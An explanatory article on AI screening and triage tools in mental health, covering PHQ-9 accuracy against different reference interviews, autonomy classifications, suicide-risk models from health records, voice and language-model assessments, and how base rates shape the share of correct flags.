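# AI Screening in Mental Health: Triage Tools, Autonomous Diagnosis and the Clinician's Decision

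## Screening, triage and diagnosis in mental health

AI screening in mental health is the use of software to estimate, from people's answers, speech or medical records, who may have a mental disorder or be at risk of suicide. The tools range from web forms that add up nine answers to chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that generate text from patterns in large collections of writing. Clinics used questionnaires and waiting-list rules on paper long before this software existed. Software changes how much can happen to a patient between the last answer and a clinician's first look at the case, and much of the argument about these tools concerns that interval.

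*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care doctors, describes a 27-year-old paralegal whose doctor was treating her for generalized anxiety disorder. Her score on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, had risen from 5 to 14. She felt worn out during the day and lay awake going over trouble with colleagues, but still enjoyed her usual activities. Her mother had died by suicide. Suppose she had completed the questionnaire online between appointments, and software had received her answers before her doctor did.

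At a minimum, software could screen her. A screen is a quick test that a service gives to many people to find those who need a fuller assessment; it does not establish a diagnosis. Her score of 14 is above the usual threshold of 10, so the system issues a notice, called a flag. Software could also triage her, which means sorting her by urgency or by the kind of care she needs. For example, it could assign her a same-day call if she had reported thoughts of death and a routine appointment if she had not.

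A diagnosis aid gives her doctor an output to weigh with other evidence, such as her family history and what she says at the appointment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives two examples in its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025). Autism diagnosis aids give clinicians a statistical estimate that a child may be autistic. Attention recorders measure impulsivity and inattention to help assess attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but do not identify whether a child has it.

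Diagnosing a patient means concluding that she does or does not have a condition such as major depressive disorder. The diagnosis is autonomous if software issues that conclusion and it takes effect without a clinician judging her individual case.

### How a psychiatric diagnosis is made

Most psychiatrists in the United States use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses. In the FDA's paraphrase, a mental disorder involves a clinically significant disturbance in thinking, emotional regulation or behaviour, associated with significant distress or with disability in social life or work. A diagnosis therefore requires symptoms that last and that interfere with the person's life.

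To meet the rule for major depression in *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001), a patient needs at least five of nine symptoms on more than half the days of the past two weeks, and one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of pleasure. Thoughts of death or self-harm count if the patient has them at all. The paralegal still takes pleasure in things, so she can meet the rule only if her mood has been low on more than half the days. Her total doesn't show whether it has, because the other seven items can add up to 21, and a tired, sleepless, distracted person could reach 14 on them alone.

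Kroenke and colleagues expect the clinician to next rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and any past manic episode, which would point to bipolar disorder. The FDA's outside advisers note that substance use and metabolic conditions can also produce psychiatric symptoms (*24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). The clinician also needs to distinguish depression from other psychiatric disorders. The paralegal's anxiety score had risen from 6 to 16 over the same period, and poor sleep and fatigue could be symptoms of either depression or anxiety.

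A clinician diagnoses depression mostly by talking to the patient. A blood test can help exclude a physical illness, but no routine test confirms depression. That may change. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes a manual that includes biological factors and everyday functioning alongside the diagnosis, though the process for adding new biological evidence has yet to be developed. Becker's Behavioral Health's *APA explores biomarkers' potential to reshape mental health diagnosis* reports that the candidate markers have not yet been validated for routine use.

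The psychiatrist Daniel Barron, writing in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, describes the clinician's brain as "sensor, evidence generator, and interpreter". Psychiatrists mostly lack external measurements like the blood pressure readings available to cardiologists. Barron thinks psychiatry should move beyond this stage, using methods such as speech analysis and passive monitoring. Until it does, developers can't check their software against physical evidence such as a tumour on a slide, so they have to test one judgement about a patient against another.

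### The PHQ-9 and the interview behind it

Developers test their tools against a reference standard, which is the best available assessment, usually a structured clinical interview. The PHQ-9 is a good example of a screen tested this way, because it is the most common depression screen in general practice and many AI tools start from something like it.

Each of the PHQ-9's nine items covers one DSM symptom. The patient rates how often each symptom has been a problem over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. In a separate, unscored question, the patient rates how difficult the problems have made work, home life and getting along with people. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Kroenke and colleagues chose these thresholds partly because they are easy for doctors to remember.

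Four terms describe how well any such screen performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the screen flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Both are calculated from people whose diagnosis is already known, but a doctor looking at a flag does not yet know whether the patient is ill. That doctor needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the screened group that has the condition, so most of the same questionnaire's flags can be right in one clinic and wrong in another.

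To measure sensitivity and specificity, Kroenke and colleagues had mental health professionals interview 580 primary care patients by telephone within 48 hours of the questionnaire, without knowing their scores. A cut-off of 10 gave a sensitivity and specificity of 88%. Those are respectable figures, but they are little help in assessing a patient who scores 14. Of the 48 people who scored between 10 and 14, the interviewers found major depression in 8, another depressive disorder in 17, and no depressive disorder in 23.

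The accuracy figures also depend on which diagnostic interview serves as the reference standard. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, liken a semistructured interview to a guided diagnostic conversation in which the interviewer asks standard questions, adds others, and uses clinical judgement to decide whether a symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, the interviewer reads a script word for word without probing further, so a person without clinical training can conduct it. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants and analysed the interview types separately. A cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 85% against semistructured interviews.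 Against fully structured interviews, sensitivity was 64% and specificity was similar.

Both groups of studies used the same questionnaire, the PHQ-9. Negeri and colleagues point to earlier findings that scripted interviews diagnose a substantial number of people whom a semistructured interview would not. When the PHQ-9 is compared with a scripted interview, it therefore appears to miss cases in people who probably did not have depression. A reported sensitivity is hard to interpret unless the developer names the interview used for comparison.

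A cut-off of 10 on the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) maximises combined sensitivity and specificity, at least against semistructured interviews, but Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to choose a cut-off that way. Single studies are also a poor guide to the best cut-off. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, which draws on the same 100 studies, the best-performing cut-off ranged from 3 to 18 across studies. The typical study had only 28 people with major depression, so much of that spread is probably due to chance.

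### Degrees of autonomy

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the procedure codes that US doctors use in billing. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classifies medical software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, and divides autonomous software into three levels. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a score or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software derives a new measure, such as a risk score, which has to be more than a sum of its inputs. On that wording, a web form that only adds up the PHQ-9 would not qualify as augmentative. Autonomous software also interprets the measure.

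Applied to the paralegal, the scheme yields four degrees that matter in practice.

| What the software does | What happens after she scores 14 | Nearest class in the AMA scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Her doctor sees a score or risk estimate and draws the conclusion | Assistive or augmentative |
| Recommends | Software proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and nothing follows until her doctor accepts it | Autonomous, Level I |
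| Acts unless a person objects | Software announces that it will enrol her in a self-help course, and does so if nobody stops it | Autonomous, Level II |
| Acts alone | Software enrols her and manages the course, while a clinician reviews its performance and may step in | Autonomous, Level III |

The important distinction is between software that recommends an action and software that acts unless someone objects. If a patient's doctor is on leave for a week, a recommendation sits in an inbox and the patient waits, whereas software of the second kind treats the doctor's silence as consent and acts. The AMA blurs this distinction by calling software autonomous even at Level I, where a physician must still accept or reject each recommendation. Its top level still assumes some physician involvement, so the scale has no place for the over-the-counter app that the FDA asked its advisers to consider,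 which would diagnose and treat depression in people who had never seen a clinician.

That discussion took place on November 6, 2025, at a meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee on generative AI in mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), outside speaker Andrew Trister, chief medical and scientific officer of the health technology company Verily, proposed that health care borrow the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. The Society of Automotive Engineers defines six levels, from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy in any driving environment). *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) classifies GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving as Level 2 systems and states that at Level 3 a human driver must be ready to take control if necessary.

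Trister argued that regulators cannot write consistent tests and safety standards for a class of product until everyone uses the same terms for it, and that a shared scale would show where each tool belongs, from wellness coaching to "fully autonomous triage and diagnostic support". Trister presented this as a personal view, not Verily's or the FDA's. The committee called a common taxonomy an important initial step, but warned that autonomous diagnosis in undiagnosed people would carry substantially greater risk.

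Clinical AI needs a shared vocabulary for levels of autonomy because researchers have been inventing their own. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses three levels, with Level 3 as full autonomy, and places no current system fully at that level. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) uses six, and its Level 3 means AI working alongside humans as a collaborator. *BehaviorSFT* (2025), which directly adapts the levels used for driving automation, applies Level 3 to software that makes some decisions within a defined clinical context while a clinician stands ready to take over. A hospital can therefore learn very little about a product's autonomy from the label "Level 3" alone.

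It is less clear whether the car is the right model. A Level 3 driver sits in the vehicle and is at risk if it crashes. A clinician who is supposed to take over from triage software may be looking at another patient, or not looking at any, when a case arises that the software cannot handle. Risk also depends on a device's impact, not just its autonomy. The slides for Trister (2025), in *Best practices and lessons learned from other fields of AI*, place an AI coach for daily habits and an "AI Doctor" on the same road to "Level 5" health, though an error by the coach would usually matter far less. The FDA records that the committee wanted a taxonomy that covered both impact and autonomy.

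### Why a tool's name does not settle its role

Suppose the paralegal's clinic buys a product sold as triage software and sets it to give an appointment to anyone who scores 15 or more. The system emails everyone else a link to self-help material and closes their referrals. The paralegal scores 14, so she gets the email and her referral is closed.

Closing a patient's referral because of a triage score decides her case, even if the product's brochure calls it something else. Nobody has diagnosed her or decided that she is well, but the result for her is much the same as if a clinician had examined her and found nothing that needed treatment. In the sample that Kroenke and colleagues interviewed, 13 of the 41 people with major depression scored below 15 on the PHQ-9, so a referral cutoff of 15 would have excluded them.

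If a nurse instead reads every file below 15 before it closes, and can telephone the patient and overrule the software, the product is doing triage, even though its code and the score are unchanged. The nurse provides a human decision point, a step at which a named clinician has the time and information to accept, reject or postpone acting on the output. This is a stricter requirement than a human in the loop, which means that a person must decide on each case before the output takes effect. A nurse with four hundred files to review in an afternoon could meet the human-in-the-loop requirement but would lack the time that a decision point requires. One participant at the FDA meeting asked how to stop companies from meeting the human-in-the-loop requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick, who runs a company with licensed counsellors behind its app, answered that the rules would have to require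 enough professionals for the number of users.

The AMA already classifies software by its output and the role that output plays in care. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* explains that doctors had wanted clearer guidance on when they must interpret an output and when it can stand alone. Even a sound classification can become outdated if the software or its use changes. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's advisers that people use some products as mental health tools even though companies market them differently, and that software first designed to write up clinicians' notes may evolve toward diagnosis.

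Services have a strong reason to let that drift happen because they are short of clinicians. The FDA reports that 57.8 million US adults have a mental illness and that, among patients who received medical care of any kind, the share with a mental health diagnosis rose from 13.5% in 2019 to 18.9% in 2023. Trister told the committee that half of the people who need mental health care do not get it. Software that can question thousands of people overnight may well help find them, but each flag calls for an interview, usually with one of the professionals who are already scarce. Negeri and colleagues warn that unnecessary assessments use up resources that could have gone to treatment. A clinic that buys a screening tool because it has too few interviewers will have more interviews to do, and the easiest way to get through them is to close referrals by score.

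## How AI screens turn answers, speech and records into a score

When a clinic closes referrals by score, its decisions depend on how the score was calculated. Anyone can check a PHQ-9 total by adding up nine numbers. Newer tools use messier data, such as five years of hospital visits or a long conversation, and the doctor usually cannot repeat the calculation. Each kind of tool also leaves out some information, which largely determines which patients it gets wrong.

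### Chatbots that choose the next question

The simplest chatbots present a standard questionnaire one item at a time and add up the answers. Ni and Jia (2026), in *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care*, note that such rule-based programs are common in screening. Many branch, so the program uses one answer to determine whether to show the next question.

A suicide questionnaire, usually given by nurses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, shows how branching works. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a six-question version of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Every patient answers questions about wishing to be dead, suicidal thoughts and suicidal behaviour. Only those who report suicidal thoughts are asked about method,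 intent and plan. The hospital then sorts the answers into four colours, from green (no reported thoughts or behaviour) to red (suicidal intent, or suicidal behaviour within the past three months). A chatbot could apply the same branching and sorting rules.

Branching spares most people three distressing questions, but it makes the result depend heavily on one answer. A patient who hides suicidal thoughts at the second question is never asked about a plan, and Wilimitis and colleagues point out that stigma keeps many patients from volunteering such thoughts. Nearly a third of the visits followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days had ended with a green result.

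Other tools use statistics to choose each question. After each answer, the program typically updates its estimate for every condition it covers, then picks the question most likely to narrow those estimates. Ni and Jia list one such tool that diagnosed mental disorders with 89% accuracy using 28 questions, but they did not assess the quality of the studies they reviewed. Their review also covers Limbic Access, a chatbot used in Britain's National Health Service. Adaptive questioning saves time, but a misunderstood early answer can do more damage than it would on a paper questionnaire because it affects which questions follow.

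### From hospital records to a 30-day probability

Vanderbilt also has a model that needs no answers from the patient. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, tested it on 77,973 adults between June 2019 and April 2020. It estimates the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days, in four steps:

1. When a patient registers for a hospital stay, an emergency visit or outpatient surgery, the software retrieves the past five years of the record.
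2. It converts the record into a row of numbers. Detailed codes become broad groups, so the antidepressant citalopram counts simply as a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor, and all schizophrenia-related codes count as one diagnosis. The row also holds the number of past hospital, emergency and surgery visits, the patient's age, sex and race, and a measure of deprivation for the home zip code.
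3. The row passes through a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of splits, for example on whether the patient has had more than two emergency visits, and each comes from a different random sample of past patients. Combining the trees' results gives a raw score.
4. A further formula turns the raw score into a realistic probability.

The last step matters because suicide attempts were far more common in the training data than in the hospital. Walsh and colleagues trained the forest on 3,250 people with a confirmed attempt and 12,695 with none, so one person in five was a case. In live use they recorded 129 attempts against 115,905 predictions, or about one in 900. A raw score from the forest would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger. To correct it, they fitted a logistic regression to the first five months of live results:

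probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × raw score))

The researchers estimated a and b from those months' data, then applied the formula to the following months. This recalibration changes the probabilities but not the order of the patients, so it cannot correct a model that ranks patients badly.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to have the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Vanderbilt model's AUC varied widely by setting.

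| Where Walsh and colleagues measured it | AUC for a suicide attempt within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Research records: confirmed attempts against people with none | 0.90 |
| Live, whole medical centre | 0.80 |
| Live, adult hospital | 0.84 |
| Live, emergency department | 0.70 |
| Live, psychiatric settings | 0.54 |

In the psychiatric settings, the model was barely better than guessing. Most patients there have the diagnoses and prescriptions that would mark someone as higher risk on a surgical ward. Psychiatric staff also treat suicide risk, so their care may prevent some of the attempts the model predicts.

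A record model also misses anything that nobody entered as a code. The paralegal's record would show an anxiety disorder and perhaps very few hospital visits. Her mother's suicide would not count, because family history is not among the predictors that Walsh and colleagues list. In the outcome data, an attempt that another hospital treated, or that nobody treated, looks the same as no attempt. The researchers also left out deaths by suicide because they lacked cause-of-death data.

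Records and questions can fill some of each other's gaps. At 30 days, Wilimitis and colleagues found an AUC of 0.73 for the record model, 0.82 for a model built on answers to the Columbia questions, and 0.87 to 0.89 for combinations of the two. One of the best combinations simply used the answers if the patient had reported anything, and the record otherwise. The top tenth of scores included 29% of attempts with the record model alone and nearly 80% with the combinations. Clinicians saw no alerts from the model until a later trial.

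### Voice: how a person speaks

Voice models analyse the sound of speech rather than the words. The software typically cuts a recording into short slices and measures features such as pitch, loudness and pauses. A classifier, trained on recordings of people with and without depression, then turns those measurements into a score. Software from Kintsugi, a Californian start-up, needed only 20 seconds of speech, which it analysed for subtle shifts in tone, energy and rhythm. A call centre or clinic could run such a test during an ordinary conversation, without anyone filling in a form.

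A voice score can mislead because depression is only one of many reasons for a flat or slow voice. A cold, a sedating drug or a week of bad sleep could plausibly have a similar effect, and the paralegal sleeps badly. To show that the score detects depression, developers need to test it on tired, ill and medicated people who are not depressed, with a clinical interview as the reference standard. Kintsugi's slides for the FDA's advisers describe a prospective, double-blind study against the SCID-5, a semistructured interview that follows the DSM and is a much stronger reference than a questionnaire.

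The FDA never ruled on the product. Kintsugi was preparing a De Novo request, the route for a device with no equivalent already on the market. Its slides mention the study as part of that submission, but the FDA summary of the November 2025 meeting calls the submission "upcoming". By February 2026 the company had closed. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that Kintsugi held talks with the FDA for four years and spent $16 million on regulatory work, but never filed.

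*It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, a news report, says that Kintsugi failed to secure FDA clearance in time. The company's closing statement says it "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which a reader could easily mistake for having obtained clearance. Kintsugi has released most of its technology as open source, so other developers can now build on models that the FDA neither cleared nor refused.

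### Language models that conduct the interview

A large language model can ask the questions as well as judge the answers. *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025) tested an interviewer that was a version of GPT-4 with written instructions and no extra training. It began with open questions, formed a provisional diagnosis, and then went through the DSM criteria for that diagnosis one at a time. Finally, without showing the participant, it estimated the likelihood of each of nine disorders. The researchers counted 50% or more as a positive result.

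The researchers recruited 303 people online, of whom 248 said a clinician had diagnosed them and 55 were healthy controls. The study was not a randomised trial. Everyone had filled in standard rating scales for an earlier study and later took the AI interview, and the researchers compared both results with the diagnoses participants reported. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, the interview had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 88%, compared with 57% and 52% for the rating scale. The two methods were about equal for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. For generalized anxiety disorder, the interview had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 39%, roughly the same as flagging 62% of people at random.

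Lund University's *AI-assisted interviews increase accuracy in diagnosing mental illness* announced that the assistant was more accurate than the scales now in use. However, the paper's results section reports no significant differences after correction for multiple comparisons, even though the p-values in its table for obsessive-compulsive disorder, autism and bipolar disorder are small enough to survive that correction. The table also gives a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.89 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but the paper's sensitivity and specificity imply a kappa of about 0.55, given 32 cases among 303 people.

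A further problem is that the study judged accuracy against diagnoses that participants reported themselves. Sikström and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have told the chatbot their diagnosis. A person whose depression had responded to treatment would also report the diagnosis, and the PHQ-9 would be marked wrong for correctly finding few symptoms in the past two weeks. The study therefore can't establish that the AI interview is better than the scales, although these problems don't show that it is worse.

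### Language models that read a transcript

Other systems score the transcript of an interview that someone else conducted. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) asked 11 open models to rate 189 interviews on the eight symptoms of the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about death and self-harm. A model can assign a probability to each possible answer. If it gives 0.2 to "not at all" (0 points), 0.5 to "several days" (1), 0.2 to "more than half the days" (2) and 0.1 to "nearly every day" (3), the symptom scores 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2. A total of 10 or more across the eight symptoms produces a flag.

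Lin varied the wording of the request, the answer format, the part of the conversation the model received and the scoring rule. Combined with the 11 models, these variations made 880 "raters". Half of them flagged a participant whose own questionnaire score was only 5. The choice of model accounted for 30% of the variation in the summed scores, and stable differences between participants accounted for 10.5%. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

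A good AUC does not prevent this, because it measures only how well a model ranks people. In typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people, of whom 30 scored 10 or more on the questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. A clinic that chose between them by AUC could have a very different waiting list depending on which it bought.

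Lin used questionnaire results from 40 participants to reset each rater's threshold, which raised average accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut the rate at which two raters disagreed about a person from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement is harder to remove because the raters rank people differently. They also may not be ranking people by depression specifically. Only 4% of raters tracked depression scores significantly more closely than post-traumatic stress scores, although the two sets of scores were so closely related that the test could not separate the conditions well.

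### Written cases and real conversations

Much of the optimism about language models in psychiatry comes from tests on vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* finds that models generally do well on them. Another review, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, counted 29 studies of screening and diagnosis. Thirteen used vignettes or other simulations, 14 analyzed existing material retrospectively, and only two were prospective.

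CapyEngine, a diagnosis aid for clinicians, uses a language model and a search program to match the symptoms a user enters against a database of DSM text, then returns a ranked list of disorders. In *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* (2026), Wang and Jiang compared it with ChatGPT-4o and three clinicians on 35 vignette questions from medical and psychology licensing exams. ChatGPT-4o most often had the right diagnosis somewhere in its first ten or first five suggestions. When only the first suggestion counted, its accuracy fell by 69 percentage points, compared with 26 for the clinicians and 14 for CapyEngine. First-suggestion accuracy did not clearly differ among the two systems and the clinicians, though the clinicians had a borderline advantage over ChatGPT-4o.

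CapyEngine was the least accurate of the three overall, so its accuracy had less room to fall. That may explain the smaller drop that Wang and Jiang describe as consistency. The test cases also limit how far any of the results apply to a clinic. Each case was 25 to 200 words long, had one correct answer, and gave the key symptoms and their duration, so someone had already done most of the interviewer's work.

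Real interviews are harder to classify. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on transcripts of 555 interviews about stressful experiences. The participants had also completed the SCID, a structured diagnostic interview, which provided a good reference standard. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 86%. The highest figure was for depression, but only 81 participants had depression, so answering "no" every time would have been 85% accurate. For anxiety disorders, the best model reached 72%, below the 73% from always answering "no". The Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for always answering "no", ranged from 0.16 to 0.38, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction.

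One reason for the weak results is that the interviewers never asked directly about symptoms. They did ask about coping and support, which seems to have affected the model's answers. When GPT-4.1 Mini missed a case of anxiety or post-traumatic stress, its written explanation often mentioned the symptoms alongside signs that the person was coping. Such explanations don't necessarily show how a model reached its answer. Even so, a clinic should worry that the model could miss patients like the paralegal, who has symptoms but still enjoys her usual activities.

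Models can also make the opposite mistake. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, they tended to score ordinary problems as symptoms, so a participant who worried about being bullied could receive a high rating for suspiciousness. Long, disorganized accounts are also harder to score. The autobiographical interviews in *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), a study of personality disorder diagnosis, often ran to more than 30 pages per patient, and the models showed bias and overconfidence.

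Language models do much better when a trained interviewer covers the relevant symptoms. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a model rated real interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia, which had systematically covered experiences such as hallucinations and unusual beliefs. The model agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Much of the gap between performance on vignettes and on real conversations therefore seems to come from the difficulty of eliciting evidence from patients.

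Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, tested a system of two AI agents on simulated patients and real people. One agent conducted the interview, and the other read the transcript and proposed up to three diagnoses, or none if the evidence was too weak. On 81 new simulated patients built from health records, the system's first diagnosis was exactly right 60.5% of the time. The researchers also interviewed 101 adult volunteers in Iran. Two psychologists saw enough evidence for a diagnosis in 43 of those transcripts, and the diagnostic agent's first diagnosis matched theirs in 29 of the 43 (67%).

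The results don't show that real people were easier to diagnose, because the two groups were scored differently. For the simulated patients, the correct answer came from the underlying record, so the system lost marks if it failed to uncover something important. For the volunteers, it came from psychologists who read the same transcript as the software. If the interviewer forgot to ask about past mania, the psychologists had no way to know about it either, and they and the software could agree on the wrong diagnosis.

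Such omissions are likely. *MentalHospital* (2026) tests models in a virtual clinic, where GPT-5.5 covered 85% of the relevant material about the patient's main complaint but only 56% of the mental status examination, which assesses how a patient appears, speaks and thinks.

Some of that evidence never reaches a transcript. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), 108 mostly early-career clinicians watched videos of three acted interviews, while ten language models read the transcripts. Each rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or not assessable, and an expert panel supplied the reference ratings. GPT-5.1 was right on 72% of items and the average clinician on 68%. For nine symptoms that a clinician has to see, such as restlessness or blunted emotional expression, GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable"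 in 17 of 27 cases. Abstaining is the right response to missing evidence, but someone still has to observe the patient to assess those symptoms.

### Why published accuracy runs high

Researchers often use a questionnaire as the reference standard because interviewing hundreds of people is slow and expensive. Lin did this, so the paper's accuracy figures measure agreement with the PHQ-8, not with a diagnosis. A model trained on questionnaire scores learns to repeat the questionnaire's mistakes, and testing it on more of those scores counts the mistakes as correct answers. If a model reproduced PHQ-9 flags perfectly, its developer could report 100% accuracy, but on the figures that Negeri and colleagues found for semistructured interviews, it would miss 15% of people with major depression and flag 15% of people without it.

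The choice of participants can inflate a tool's measured accuracy just as much. AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one person with the condition and one without, in which the model gives the higher score to the person who has it. Comparing people who have an established illness with healthy volunteers produces many easy pairs. The Vanderbilt model's AUC was 0.90 when it compared people who had a confirmed suicide attempt with people who had no history of one, but it fell to 0.80 among patients as they arrived. Doctors need the most help with people in between, such as those who score 10 to 14 on the PHQ-9, and a study that recruits only clear cases and healthy controls includes few of them. People who already have a diagnosis may also describe their symptoms in clinical terms that someone seeking help for the first time has not learned.

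Good results in one place may not carry over to another. Walsh and colleagues found that the AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.54 within a single medical centre. Lin applied corrections calculated on the original interviews to 86 new ones from a related collection, in which 34% of participants were above the questionnaire threshold. Subtracting each rater's average error should have brought the share flagged close to that figure, but it cut the typical share from 51% to 23%. Resetting the flagging threshold to match the proportion of cases worked better, with 37% flagged.

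Systems also tend to do worse on new cases than on the ones developers used to build them. The first diagnosis from Mohammadi and colleagues' system was right for 83% of the simulated patients they used during development and 60.5% of the new ones, though the new group also had a wider range of disorders.

Larger studies across several hospitals can address part of this. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared language models on 9,923 inpatient records in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*. But inpatient records contain what hospital staff have already asked, observed and chosen to write down, so a model that diagnoses accurately from them may still do poorly with a new patient who has no notes yet.

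## False positives, base rates and the choice of threshold

Even if a developer has measured a tool's sensitivity and specificity in the right patients, against a proper interview, a clinic needs the base rate to work out how many of the tool's flags will be correct.

### What a flag means in a cohort of 10,000

The formula for positive predictive value combines the three figures:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

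The numerator is the share of everyone screened who have the condition and are flagged. The second term in the denominator is the share who are flagged but don't have it.

A hypothetical cohort of 10,000 adults, 10% of whom have depression, is screened with a tool that has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. These percentages are realistic. Negeri and colleagues found the same sensitivity and specificity for the PHQ-9 when compared with semistructured interviews. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports that 4,541 participants in the same studies, or 10%, had major depression.

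| | Depression | No depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 850 | 1,350 | 2,200 |
| No flag | 150 | 7,650 | 7,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Only 850 of the 2,200 flags, or 39%, are correct. People without depression outnumber people with it by nine to one, so wrongly flagging 15% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 85% of the people who have it. The screen is much better at ruling depression out, since only about 2% of the people it doesn't flag have depression.

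Official estimates are in the same range or lower. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) estimates that the PHQ-9 would produce 9 true positives, 13 false positives and 2 missed cases per 100 people, which would make 41% of flags correct. The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for depression in adults* (2026) estimates that 10% to 32% of flags from depression questionnaires are correct in the general population.

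Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is rarer, and its usual adult questionnaire does worse. For *Does the format of the adult ADHD self-report scale influence screen-positive rates?*, Kraut, Ono and colleagues (2026) gave the questionnaire to patients at a Canadian family practice. Of those without an existing diagnosis, 24% screened positive, although the disorder affects an estimated 2% to 7% of adults. Earlier studies they cite found that only 12% to 22% of positive results were correct.

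The likelihood ratio describes the tool's performance separately from the prevalence of depression in the population. It equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. Multiplying the odds of depression before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. In the cohort, the odds rise from 1:9 to 5.7:9, which is again a probability of 39%.

A high positive predictive value may therefore be a poor measure of a tool's accuracy. *Utility of the PHQ-9 to identify major depressive disorder in adult patients*, a study in Spanish primary care, reports a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 67% at the usual cut-off of 10, but a positive predictive value of 88%. Those figures imply that about 72% of the participants had major depression. In the 10,000-person cohort, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 950 true flags and 2,970 false ones, so only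 24% of the flags would be correct.

The relevant base rate for the paralegal is the rate among patients who are already in treatment for anxiety and whose scores are rising. It is probably well above 10%, so her flag should carry more weight than the same flag for a stranger who filled in a web form.

### Why suicide is harder to predict

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk of suicide in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital at about 0.5%, or 50 in 10,000 people. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 40 of those 50 people and 995 of the other 9,950, so about 4% of its flags would be correct. Its likelihood ratio is 8, better than the depression screen's 5.7, so the drop from the screen's 39% is due entirely to the lower base rate.

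Raising both sensitivity and specificity to 95% would still leave only about 9% of flags correct. For half the flags to be correct while the model found 40 of the 50, its specificity would have to be 99.6%.

Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies that used machine learning to predict suicide or self-harm treated in hospital. Likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, but sensitivity was only about 45% in the studies that followed whole groups of patients. The models in those studies therefore classed as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. The reviewers judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

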